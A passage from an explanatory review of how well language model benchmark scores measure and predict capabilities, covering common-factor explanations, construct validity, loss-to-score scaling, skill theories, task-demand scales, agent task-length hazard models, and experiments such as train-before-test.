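Suppose there are 10,000 such skills, which vary independently between models, and each score is the sum of the skills that the benchmark uses. The science benchmark uses 8,100 of them, mathematics 6,400, programming 4,900 and translation 3,600, all picked at random. Science and mathematics would then share about 81% of 6,400 skills, or 5,184. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

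5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72.

The other five correlations also have the right values, although there is no general ability. All four benchmarks happen to use about 900 of the same skills, but these skills vary independently, so they don't act as a single factor.

The two explanations imply different effects of training. Suppose a developer trains a model until its translation score rises by one standard deviation. In Thomson's account, if all the skills used in translation improve equally, the science score rises by 0.54 standard deviations. In Spearman's account, the science score rises by 1.5 standard deviations if the training worked by raising *g*, and not at all if it improved only the part specific to translation. The developer can't determine from the table of correlations which result to expect.

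In another explanation, abilities strengthen each other as they develop. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that this can make all the tests correlate positively without any common cause. With two abilities, the levels at which they eventually settle can be written as

x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels the abilities would reach alone, and M is how much each helps the other. Even if K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities have a correlation of 2M/(1 + M²). An M of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.55.

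In children, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading builds vocabulary. Similarly, a language model that understands English better might learn more from a mathematics textbook. If so, the correlations depend on how the model learned, and a developer could weaken them by changing the order or mixture of the training material.

Finally, the correlations may come from shared training data and compute. More compute usually improves many abilities at once, even if nothing inside the models connects them. A benchmark that closely follows compute should then predict many other benchmarks, much as a climate variable that closely follows carbon dioxide predicts many others.

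Kearns found some evidence for this. The average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size.

That conclusion seems too strong, because size accounts for only 47% of the variation in the factor, and most of the correlation between tasks remains without it. Kearns also writes that including size in the analysis shows the dominant factor to be illusory, but the factor seems to have split into three because the scores were adjusted for the S-shaped curve. With that adjustment, the three factors accounted for almost the same shares of the shared variance when size was included (41%, 36% and 14%) as when it was left out (41%, 37% and 14%).

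The sample is also less informative than 4,395 separate models would be, because near-copies add little evidence, as is true of climate models that share code. Kearns describes an earlier study of the same leaderboard in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones.

These explanations can also be true together. Extra compute might improve thousands of elementary skills, some of which then make others easier to learn. Forecasters would still need to know how much each process contributes, because a new training method could change one without affecting the others.

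Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor describing differences between people can't simply be read as a cause within one person. Showing that it is a cause requires a model of the processes inside the individual. Similarly, even a well-supported common factor could describe how 84 language models differ without corresponding to any component of a single model. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) also call for mechanistic models of cognition that can explain the patterns found across individuals, in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*.

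### What makes a benchmark valid

Psychologists use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. They disagree about what this requires. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

By this definition, a mathematics benchmark is valid only if language models really have a mathematical ability and differences in that ability produce differences in the scores. High correlations with other mathematics benchmarks aren't enough to show this, because all of the benchmarks might be measuring something else, such as training on similar questions.

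The more widely held view, associated with Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, is that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a benchmark is valid without saying what one wants to conclude from it. The same score might be a good basis for choosing which of two models to test further but a poor basis for letting either of them grade exams.

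The causal definition is closer to what climate scientists require of a mechanism. It also helps explain when a forecast should work. If a benchmark and a target task are both valid measures of the same capability, the capability drives both scores, so one can predict the other. Compute could instead drive both scores, in which case the forecast might work well even though neither score was a valid measure of the capability it is named for.

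The definition, though, sets no minimum for how much of the variation the attribute must cause. If mathematical ability caused 10% of the differences in a benchmark's scores and exposure to the questions caused the rest, the benchmark would still satisfy both conditions. Caldwell and colleagues dealt with a similar problem with feedbacks by requiring one dominant source. Benchmark designers would probably need a similar rule.

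The view based on use also has the practical advantage of not requiring a causal account of a capability where none is needed. Someone who wants to save money by skipping an evaluation needs only an accurate prediction of its score. A causal account is hard to do without when people use the score to decide whether a model is safe to release or fit for unfamiliar work, because they are then relying on the capability in conditions the benchmark didn't cover.

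Researchers often look for two patterns of correlation. Tests of the same attribute should agree with each other, which is called convergent validity, and they should agree less with tests of other attributes, which is called discriminant validity. Language model benchmarks show convergent validity more clearly than discriminant validity. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one they were predicting, they found no significant loss of accuracy. If a mathematics score is about as easy to predict without other mathematics scores, those scores probably don't share much that is specifically mathematical. However, their second factor does separate some kinds of task from others, so the benchmarks aren't completely interchangeable.

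Good results on both tests would still not settle the causal question. Kearns describes the new model's factors as valid estimates of capabilities, as far as BIG-Bench Hard alone can show, but also says that the analysis gives no rigorous basis for causal claims. Under Borsboom's definition, validity is itself a causal claim, so the second statement undermines the first.

### What benchmark designers report

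Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how designers justify their benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its designers claimed.

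Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. And 61% of the definitions described a composite of several abilities. "Agentic capabilities", for example, can include working out what the user wants and producing output in the right format. This makes Borsboom's first condition hard to apply, because there may be no single attribute whose existence could be established.

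Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the standard for evidence was fairly lenient. Using real-world tasks counted, as did suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Such evidence can make a benchmark more relevant, but it doesn't show that the intended ability causes the differences in scores. About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the minimum needed to look for convergent validity.

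Just 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a forecaster can't tell whether a two-point difference between models is real.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This disagreement is unlikely to change the main findings, since even a sizeable error would leave a large share of benchmarks without evidence of validity.

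Bean and colleagues also give an example of how a benchmark can hide a weakness that every model shares. Many mathematics benchmarks take questions from the AIME, an American school competition that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so high scores may not carry over to problems with larger numbers, on which language models have done worse. Adding more questions from the same competition would make the scores more precise but wouldn't reveal this weakness.

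## Candidate mechanisms linking benchmark scores to capability

Researchers have proposed at least four mechanisms that could link a language model's benchmark scores to its performance on other tasks. They concern how well the model predicts text, which elementary skills it has learned, which abilities a task demands, and at how many points a long task can go wrong. The evidence is much stronger for some mechanisms than for others, and they don't all explain the same thing.

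### From training loss to score

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Since the correct answer to a benchmark question is also text, a model that predicts text better should usually give that answer a higher probability. A loss of 3 on the answer corresponds to a probability of 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

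A scoring rule then turns this probability into a score. Multiple-choice scoring usually involves four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed answers.
4. Count the question as right if the correct answer has the largest share.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how each step affects the correlation between scores and compute. They calculated the correlation separately for every question in twelve benchmarks, using five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 doesn't change how the models rank, so it left rank correlations unchanged.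 After step 3, only about 40% were still above 0.75, and step 4 weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Replacing step 4 with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right answer, didn't restore the correlation lost at step 3.

The trouble comes from the wrong answers. In this invented example, a larger model gives the correct answer five times as much probability as a smaller one does, but gets the question wrong:

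| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong answer A | 1% | 12% |
| Wrong answer B | 0.5% | 2% |
| Wrong answer C | 0.5% | 1% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong answers tends to rise with compute, as the probability of the correct answer does. But even when the correct answer is equally likely, the probability of the wrong answers varies by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't make the score predictable, because a shift of probability from one wrong answer to another can change the score without an opposite shift to cancel it. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question.

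Other benchmarks ask the model to work out an answer instead of choosing one. Suppose that an answer takes ten steps, that the steps fail independently, and that a single mistake makes the result wrong. If p is the chance of getting each step right, then

score = p¹⁰.

On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.50 answers only 0.1% of questions correctly. The score rises to 35% at p = 0.90 and 74% at p = 0.97. Steady improvement can therefore look sudden, as with the sigmoid described earlier. If the loss per step is L = −ln p, the score is e^(−10L), so the number of steps determines how sharply the score responds to the loss.

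If this chain is right, one benchmark predicts another because the same fall in loss makes the answers to both more likely. Two models with the same loss should then get similar scores, whatever their sizes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies in which this was generally true. In the best case, they write, the relation has the form

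score = a e^(cx) + b,

where x measures the loss on a chosen body of text and a, b and c are fitted numbers.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good fits, and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. As the loss improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

Some of these failures don't count against the mechanism. When the weakest models start with a low p, the ten-step calculation predicts a score that stays low and then jumps. Scores that get worse are harder to explain, although a growing probability on one attractive wrong answer could explain them.

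A more basic difficulty is that a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code. Choosing the text is much like choosing a predictor for an emergent constraint, and a forecaster who tries several texts can find a good fit by luck.

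Trends also differed between studies. Lourie and colleagues show three examples among ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On one test of common sense, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. On another task, one study showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, which is a problem with the sample and not the mechanism.

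Better evidence against the chain would be a group of models with the same loss on text closely resembling the benchmark but consistently different scores. Many newer models may already fit this description. After these models learn to predict text, developers now train them further with rewards for correct answers, which can raise a score without lowering the original loss.

### Elementary skills

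Training loss is an average, so it doesn't show what a model has learned. Skill-based theories try to describe this. In Thomson's account of intelligence, described earlier, tests correlate because each draws on a sample of many elementary skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests that a neural network's knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta. It adds to Thomson's account by suggesting that a network learns the most frequently used quanta first.

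This can explain why the loss falls smoothly even if each skill arrives suddenly. Suppose that the kth most common skill is needed in a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model that has learned the n most common skills still does badly wherever the text needs one of the others, so its remaining loss is proportional to

Σ_{k>n} 1/k^(1+α) ≈ 1/(α n^α).

With an α of 0.1, doubling the number of skills the model has learned reduces the remaining loss by about 7%. The score on a benchmark that depends on one rare skill would jump when the model learns that skill, while the score on a benchmark that draws on hundreds of skills would rise gradually.

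The theory also suggests why a single factor explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In Thomson's model, skills varied independently. But if all models learn skills in the same order because they train on similar text, a model that has the thousandth skill also has the 999 before it, and the number of skills it has, n, describes everything it can do. Scores on every benchmark would then rise with n, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though the models have no general ability. Training on a different mixture of text would change the order, so models trained on an unusual amount of computer code might depart from the common pattern mainly on programming.

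Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on simple artificial datasets. For real language models, they sorted the models' behaviour into skills using gradients, which show how each piece of text would change the network in training. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law with the exponent the theory requires. They didn't infer the skills from benchmark scores, which strengthens the test, because skills inferred that way could easily explain any pattern of correlations after the fact.

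The quantization model assumes that a network must encounter a skill a fixed number of times to learn it. Learning the kth skill then takes time proportional to k^(1+α), and the loss remaining after S training steps is proportional to S^(−α/(1+α)). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the model predicts well how the loss falls as networks get larger, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The assumption about when skills are learned therefore seems wrong, or at least incomplete.

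*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives from more basic assumptions the power law that Michaud and colleagues had only conjectured. But the derivation also suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, rather than one after another. In that case n no longer fully describes a model, and even scores on a benchmark that needs a single skill could improve smoothly.

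Most useful tasks combine several skills, and there are far too many combinations for a model to see examples of each. A thousand basic skills can form about 500,000 pairs and about eight trillion groups of five. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how a model could become competent at combinations it has rarely or never seen. They assume that loss declines with scale, as observed, and use a statistical model to relate loss to competence at each skill. Their mathematics implies that competence at combinations emerges at nearly the same scale as competence at the basic skills.

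If so, forecasters could use a benchmark of basic skills to anticipate abilities that nobody has tested. This inference depends heavily on the statistical assumptions about how text draws on skills. Arora and Goyal also avoid analysing the training process, so they explain what the falling loss implies about skills but not how the network acquires them.

Skill theories differ on whether new abilities should appear suddenly. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) models skills as points in a network, with advanced skills building on simpler ones. In this theory, a language model can do a task only if the points for all the required skills are connected. Such networks tend to become connected abruptly as links are added, so the ability appears abruptly too. Another skill theory predicts a smooth rise, so the shape of a benchmark curve can't confirm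 the general idea of skills.

More specific predictions could refute the explanation that scores on two benchmarks correlate because the benchmarks require the same skills. A researcher would have to list the shared skills before looking at the correlation, then check whether the scores rise together when models acquire those skills. If models trained on similar text often learned rare skills but not common ones, that would be evidence against the quantization model in particular.

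### Task demands and ability profiles

Another approach is to start with the tasks and work out what each one requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduces 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

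The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the people's consensus.

Then they tested 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. For knowledge of natural science, for example, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. They plotted each model's success rate against the demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

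This ability is meant to be a property of the model, not the test. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the designers had included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would not have changed. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, whereas principal components can change whenever someone adds new ones.

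The proposed explanation is that a model fails a question when one of the question's demands exceeds the model's corresponding ability. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low, and improving its other abilities shouldn't help.

For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict whether the model would answer a particular question correctly, using the demand ratings and the model's past results. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text instead of the demand ratings. One averaged numerical representations of the words, and the other was a small language model trained for the task. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure.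 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings worsened the least on benchmarks that the program had never seen. The program's predicted probabilities were also close to the real success rates, with an average error of about four percentage points even on unfamiliar benchmarks. But its predictions were worse for some of the stronger models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions, since the best models still answered many level-5 questions correctly. They suggest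 adding levels up to 10. The shortage matters more now that models are much stronger.

Reading an AUROC as a success rate can make the results look better than they are. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's general-audience account of the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is close to the AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 that Zhou and colleagues reported for those models on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82.

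The predictions are stronger evidence that the ratings are useful than that the explanation is right. The program learns which combinations of ratings go with success and never uses the ability profiles. It would work equally well if the ratings were only good descriptions of what makes questions hard. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predict success almost as well as all 18, so good predictions don't require 18 separate abilities. Because one language model produced every rating, a question that seems difficult may get high ratings on several scales.

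Even so, the ratings are evidence about construct validity. For example, the reasoning questions from one civil service exam also required a good deal of several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish one level of ability from another. Other researchers have used the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions (*Scales++*, 2025), which saves computing time but doesn't test the explanation.

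A direct test would compare a model's abilities with each question's demands before the model answers. The explanation would fail if the model often succeeded on questions whose demands were well above its abilities, or if raising one ability helped just as much on questions that don't demand it. It would also be in doubt if a model's ability on a scale depended greatly on which benchmark supplied the questions.

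### A constant chance of failure per unit of task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how success declines as tasks get longer. Its original set contained 170 tasks, mostly in software and computing, each with the time that a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fits the results. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, seems to have the same chance of failing in every minute of the work, where the minutes are those a person would need. Then

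success = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting success to 0.8 gives t = 0.322h.

The suggested mechanism is the one in the ten-step calculation. A long task consists of many smaller ones, the agent has to complete all of them, and it rarely recovers from a mistake. If so, a score on tasks of one length predicts success at every other length. An agent with an h of one hour should complete 71% of half-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes, so it should have had an 80% success rate on tasks of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is 0.25 of h instead of the predicted 0.32. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

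A more flexible curve later changed Ord's mind. The Weibull curve is

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is the constant-hazard rule. When it is below 1, the chance of failure per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis in which κ was below 1 for every agent and clustered around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The difference hardly matters near the middle of the curve but is large at the ends, as the predictions for an agent with an h of one hour show:

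| Required success rate | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Declining hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and its estimate of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time is about 20 times the Weibull's. Ord concluded that nobody knows the true length. Much useful work needs 99% reliability.

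But κ can be below 1 even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord's 2025 paper had already mentioned this in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with an h of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Overall, it succeeds 55% of the time at one hour and 25% at four hours. A single constant hazard that gave 55% at one hour would give only 9% at four hours. The hazard seems to decline because most of the long tasks the agent completes are the easy kind.

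Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. Any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or equally from tasks in which the hazard rises. More tasks and better measurements of the curve wouldn't show which is true, because each task appears at only one length.

Running every task more than once helps separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. If an agent succeeds half the time, it might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always complete half the tasks and never the rest. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Zhao used this kind of agreement to analyze METR's repeated runs. None of the main analyses gave significant evidence of a declining hazard, and many suggested that the hazard rises for the strongest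 agents. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the rise held for only three of the five strongest agents in METR's older data and for none of ten in the newer data.

All of these analyses assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with a chain of small calculations, where each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The steps were identical, so the drop can't be due to harder steps.

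In further runs, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the question, although the extra numbers added only 144 tokens. Asking Qwen3-8B for more steps without lengthening the lists made little difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task grew to 96 steps, and the longer lists explained only about half of that loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

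These results contradict a constant chance of failure on this task. They come from two fairly small models doing arithmetic, so they don't show that METR's tasks behave the same way. But longer software tasks probably also come with longer instructions and more files to read. If so, an agent could be more likely to fail from the first minute, and the curve would partly measure how demanding long tasks are. To find out, evaluators would have to record whether each run is still correct at fixed points, on tasks that begin identically but differ in length.

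### Which candidates explain the scores

The chain from loss to score contains the best-established mechanism. The second half of the chain is arithmetic, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed in real models which scoring step breaks the link to compute. But the mechanism explains the score, not the capability. If the test questions were in the training text, the loss on their answers falls and the score rises through the same chain. Performance elsewhere does not change, so a forecaster still needs to know why the loss fell.

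Of the four candidates, only skill theories give a reason why learning one task should help with another and also imply when it shouldn't. But the evidence for them mostly concerns loss on ordinary text, not benchmark scores. In the terms Hall and colleagues use for emergent constraints, skill theories offer a plausible mechanism that researchers have not yet verified for the relation forecasters use.

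The demand scales are mainly descriptive, though very useful. They passed an out-of-sample test on unfamiliar benchmarks, and they predict which ability must improve before a model can answer a given question. The scales are more specific than a principal component, but so far the ratings have shown only which questions are hard, not that a missing ability makes a model fail.

The constant-hazard model now looks like the weakest explanation. Ord offered its fit as indirect evidence that agents fail because long tasks contain many steps, and that may still be true. But differences between tasks, or a hazard that rises or falls, can produce the same curve. The curve summarizes METR's results and helps to interpolate between them. Beyond the lengths and success rates that METR has measured well, it depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the scores.

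The candidates could also be parts of one account. Learning a skill might raise the chance of getting each step right from 0.90 to 0.97, which would raise the score on a ten-step problem from 35% to 74%. The demand ratings might show which other problems need that skill. In the snow-albedo case, the same contrast between snowy and bare ground appears in the equations for both X and Y. For language models, the equivalent would be an identified skill that affects the probability of a correct step in both the benchmark and the task someone wants to forecast.

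## Testing a proposed mechanism in language models

A strong correlation between two benchmarks is compatible with all four candidates, so researchers need tests that could rule some out. The weakest tests reanalyse existing scores, while stronger ones retrain the models, change the questions or disable parts of the network, much as climate modellers switch off a convection scheme. Researchers have tried each of these tests on language models, though seldom on the same models and benchmarks.

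### Inferring causes from a leaderboard

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to infer from benchmark scores alone which capabilities influence which others. They used a public leaderboard that scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks, including tests of instruction following, advanced mathematics and general reasoning. Developers had made most of the models by fine-tuning (further training) a few widely used base models.

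The base model is a common cause of all its variants' scores. Suppose the variants of one base model average 40% on reasoning and 10% on mathematics, and those of another average 60% and 40%. Reasoning and mathematics will correlate across the whole collection even if they are unrelated among the variants of each base. Jin and colleagues therefore identified the base model of 3,360 entries and analysed each group of variants separately. They also predicted hidden scores of Qwen2.5-14B variants more accurately using data from that group alone than using the whole leaderboard.

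They assumed that three capabilities lie behind the scores and affect each other in a fixed order:

z₁ = e₁

z₂ = az₁ + e₂

z₃ = bz₁ + cz₂ + e₃

The e terms are independent influences, such as fine-tuning that improves one capability directly. The strengths a, b and c can differ between base models, but each benchmark score must be the same weighted sum of the three capabilities in every group. This restriction gives the method a chance of finding the direction of influence. Within one group, the influence behind a correlation could run either way, but few orderings fit several groups at once. The researchers tried every ordering and kept the one that fitted best.

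The analysis produced a causal chain from general problem solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics. The chain fitted the variants of four base models well, two Llama and two Qwen. The researchers had left out a fifth base model because the fit was better without it, and they note that their causal conclusions apply only to the four. On their project page, they report repeating the analysis with two more base models. The link from instruction following to mathematics held up, but the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the first link is less secure.

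They also tried changing the suspected cause. They fine-tuned four base models on about 500 examples from the instruction-following benchmark and tested them again:

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

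Mathematics performance improved only in the two Qwen models, which had the smallest gains in instruction following. The fitted chain has a stronger second link for Qwen than for Llama, but it is still hard to reconcile with the lack of any mathematics improvement in Llama-3-8B. The training examples also came from the benchmark itself, so the instruction-following scores may have risen more than the ability did.

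The label on the second capability is also questionable. Its formula weights the instruction-following score by 0.93 and the mathematics score by 0.77, so a model that improves only in mathematics also gets a higher value for "instruction following". The scores may also have a common cause other than the base model. A developer who wants a good all-round assistant may add both instructions and mathematics to the fine-tuning data, which would raise both scores without either ability affecting the other. The chain is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

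### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested a different explanation for high scores. Developers increasingly train models on practice material for common kinds of test, such as multiple-choice questions. This is legitimate and differs from training on the actual test questions, but some developers do it more than others. A newer model might therefore beat an older one mainly because it was trained on more of this material.

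They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices, and fitted

accuracy = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN.

C is the compute used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above r. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

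The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data and tested it again. The data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. They also tested the explanation by deliberately creating an advantage, fine-tuning some copies of the older models on this data but not others.

| Comparison | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
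|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The third row is the strongest evidence, because it shows that practice alone can produce a gap of the right size. The second row shows that practice can also remove the gap between generations. Models with more compute still scored higher after the practice, and scores followed compute more closely than before, so the models had not all reached the same ceiling.

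This still doesn't prove that the newer models gained their advantage through practice, because their training data is mostly secret. On GSM8K, the newer models may instead have learned more mathematics, and the older ones may have caught up by training on 600,000 problems. Equal practice would then have erased a real difference in ability. This is less of a worry for MMLU, where a change of question format gives separate evidence.

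The experiment also matters for the general factor that researchers find in benchmark scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the experiment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Tau is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After this fine-tuning, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

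With equal practice, the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. The share should have fallen if uneven practice had created the general factor. Uneven practice therefore seems to add noise around a common factor. This doesn't show that the factor is a single ability, because the factor also rises with compute.

Equal practice also strengthened the link between loss and score. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on the benchmarks. The average agreement was 0.48 for the models as released and 0.74 after equal practice. For base models, loss measured before any practice predicted the benchmark rankings after practice even better, at 0.78, so the practice didn't create the relation. For models already trained to follow instructions,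 the figure was only 0.51, because that training tends to make ordinary text harder for them to predict.

These results cover models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This may have been justified, but it probably made the remaining benchmarks agree more closely. The rankings describe what models can do after fine-tuning, so someone who plans to use a model as released still needs to know how it performs without that training.

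### Asking the same question in another form

If a score reflects knowledge, it should not depend much on how the question is asked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on ARC Challenge and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators normally score these tests by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. With this method, newer models had almost no advantage over older ones at equal compute (0.1 and 1.2 points). When the researchers listed the answers and asked the model to pick one, the advantage rose to 12.0 and 11.4 points, although the questions were the same.

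They also made the opposite change to MMLU, removing the answer choices it normally lists. The newer models' advantage fell from about 7 points to 0.8. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because a model that had memorized the answers to ARC should have done well in both formats.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose intermediate versions are public. The study tested the facts at 105 points in training, using six formats that included open questions, gaps to fill in, multiple choice, and statements to judge true or false.

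If the model stores each fact in one place, it should be able to use that fact in every format it has learned to handle. For example, if it can complete "The capital of France is" and can answer many multiple-choice questions about other facts, it should also pick Paris from a list. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% for the larger OLMo-3.1-32B. The rate depends on how confident a model has to be before a fact counts as known. With a stricter threshold, it fell to 33.5% for the larger model but rose slightly to 49.2% for the smaller one.

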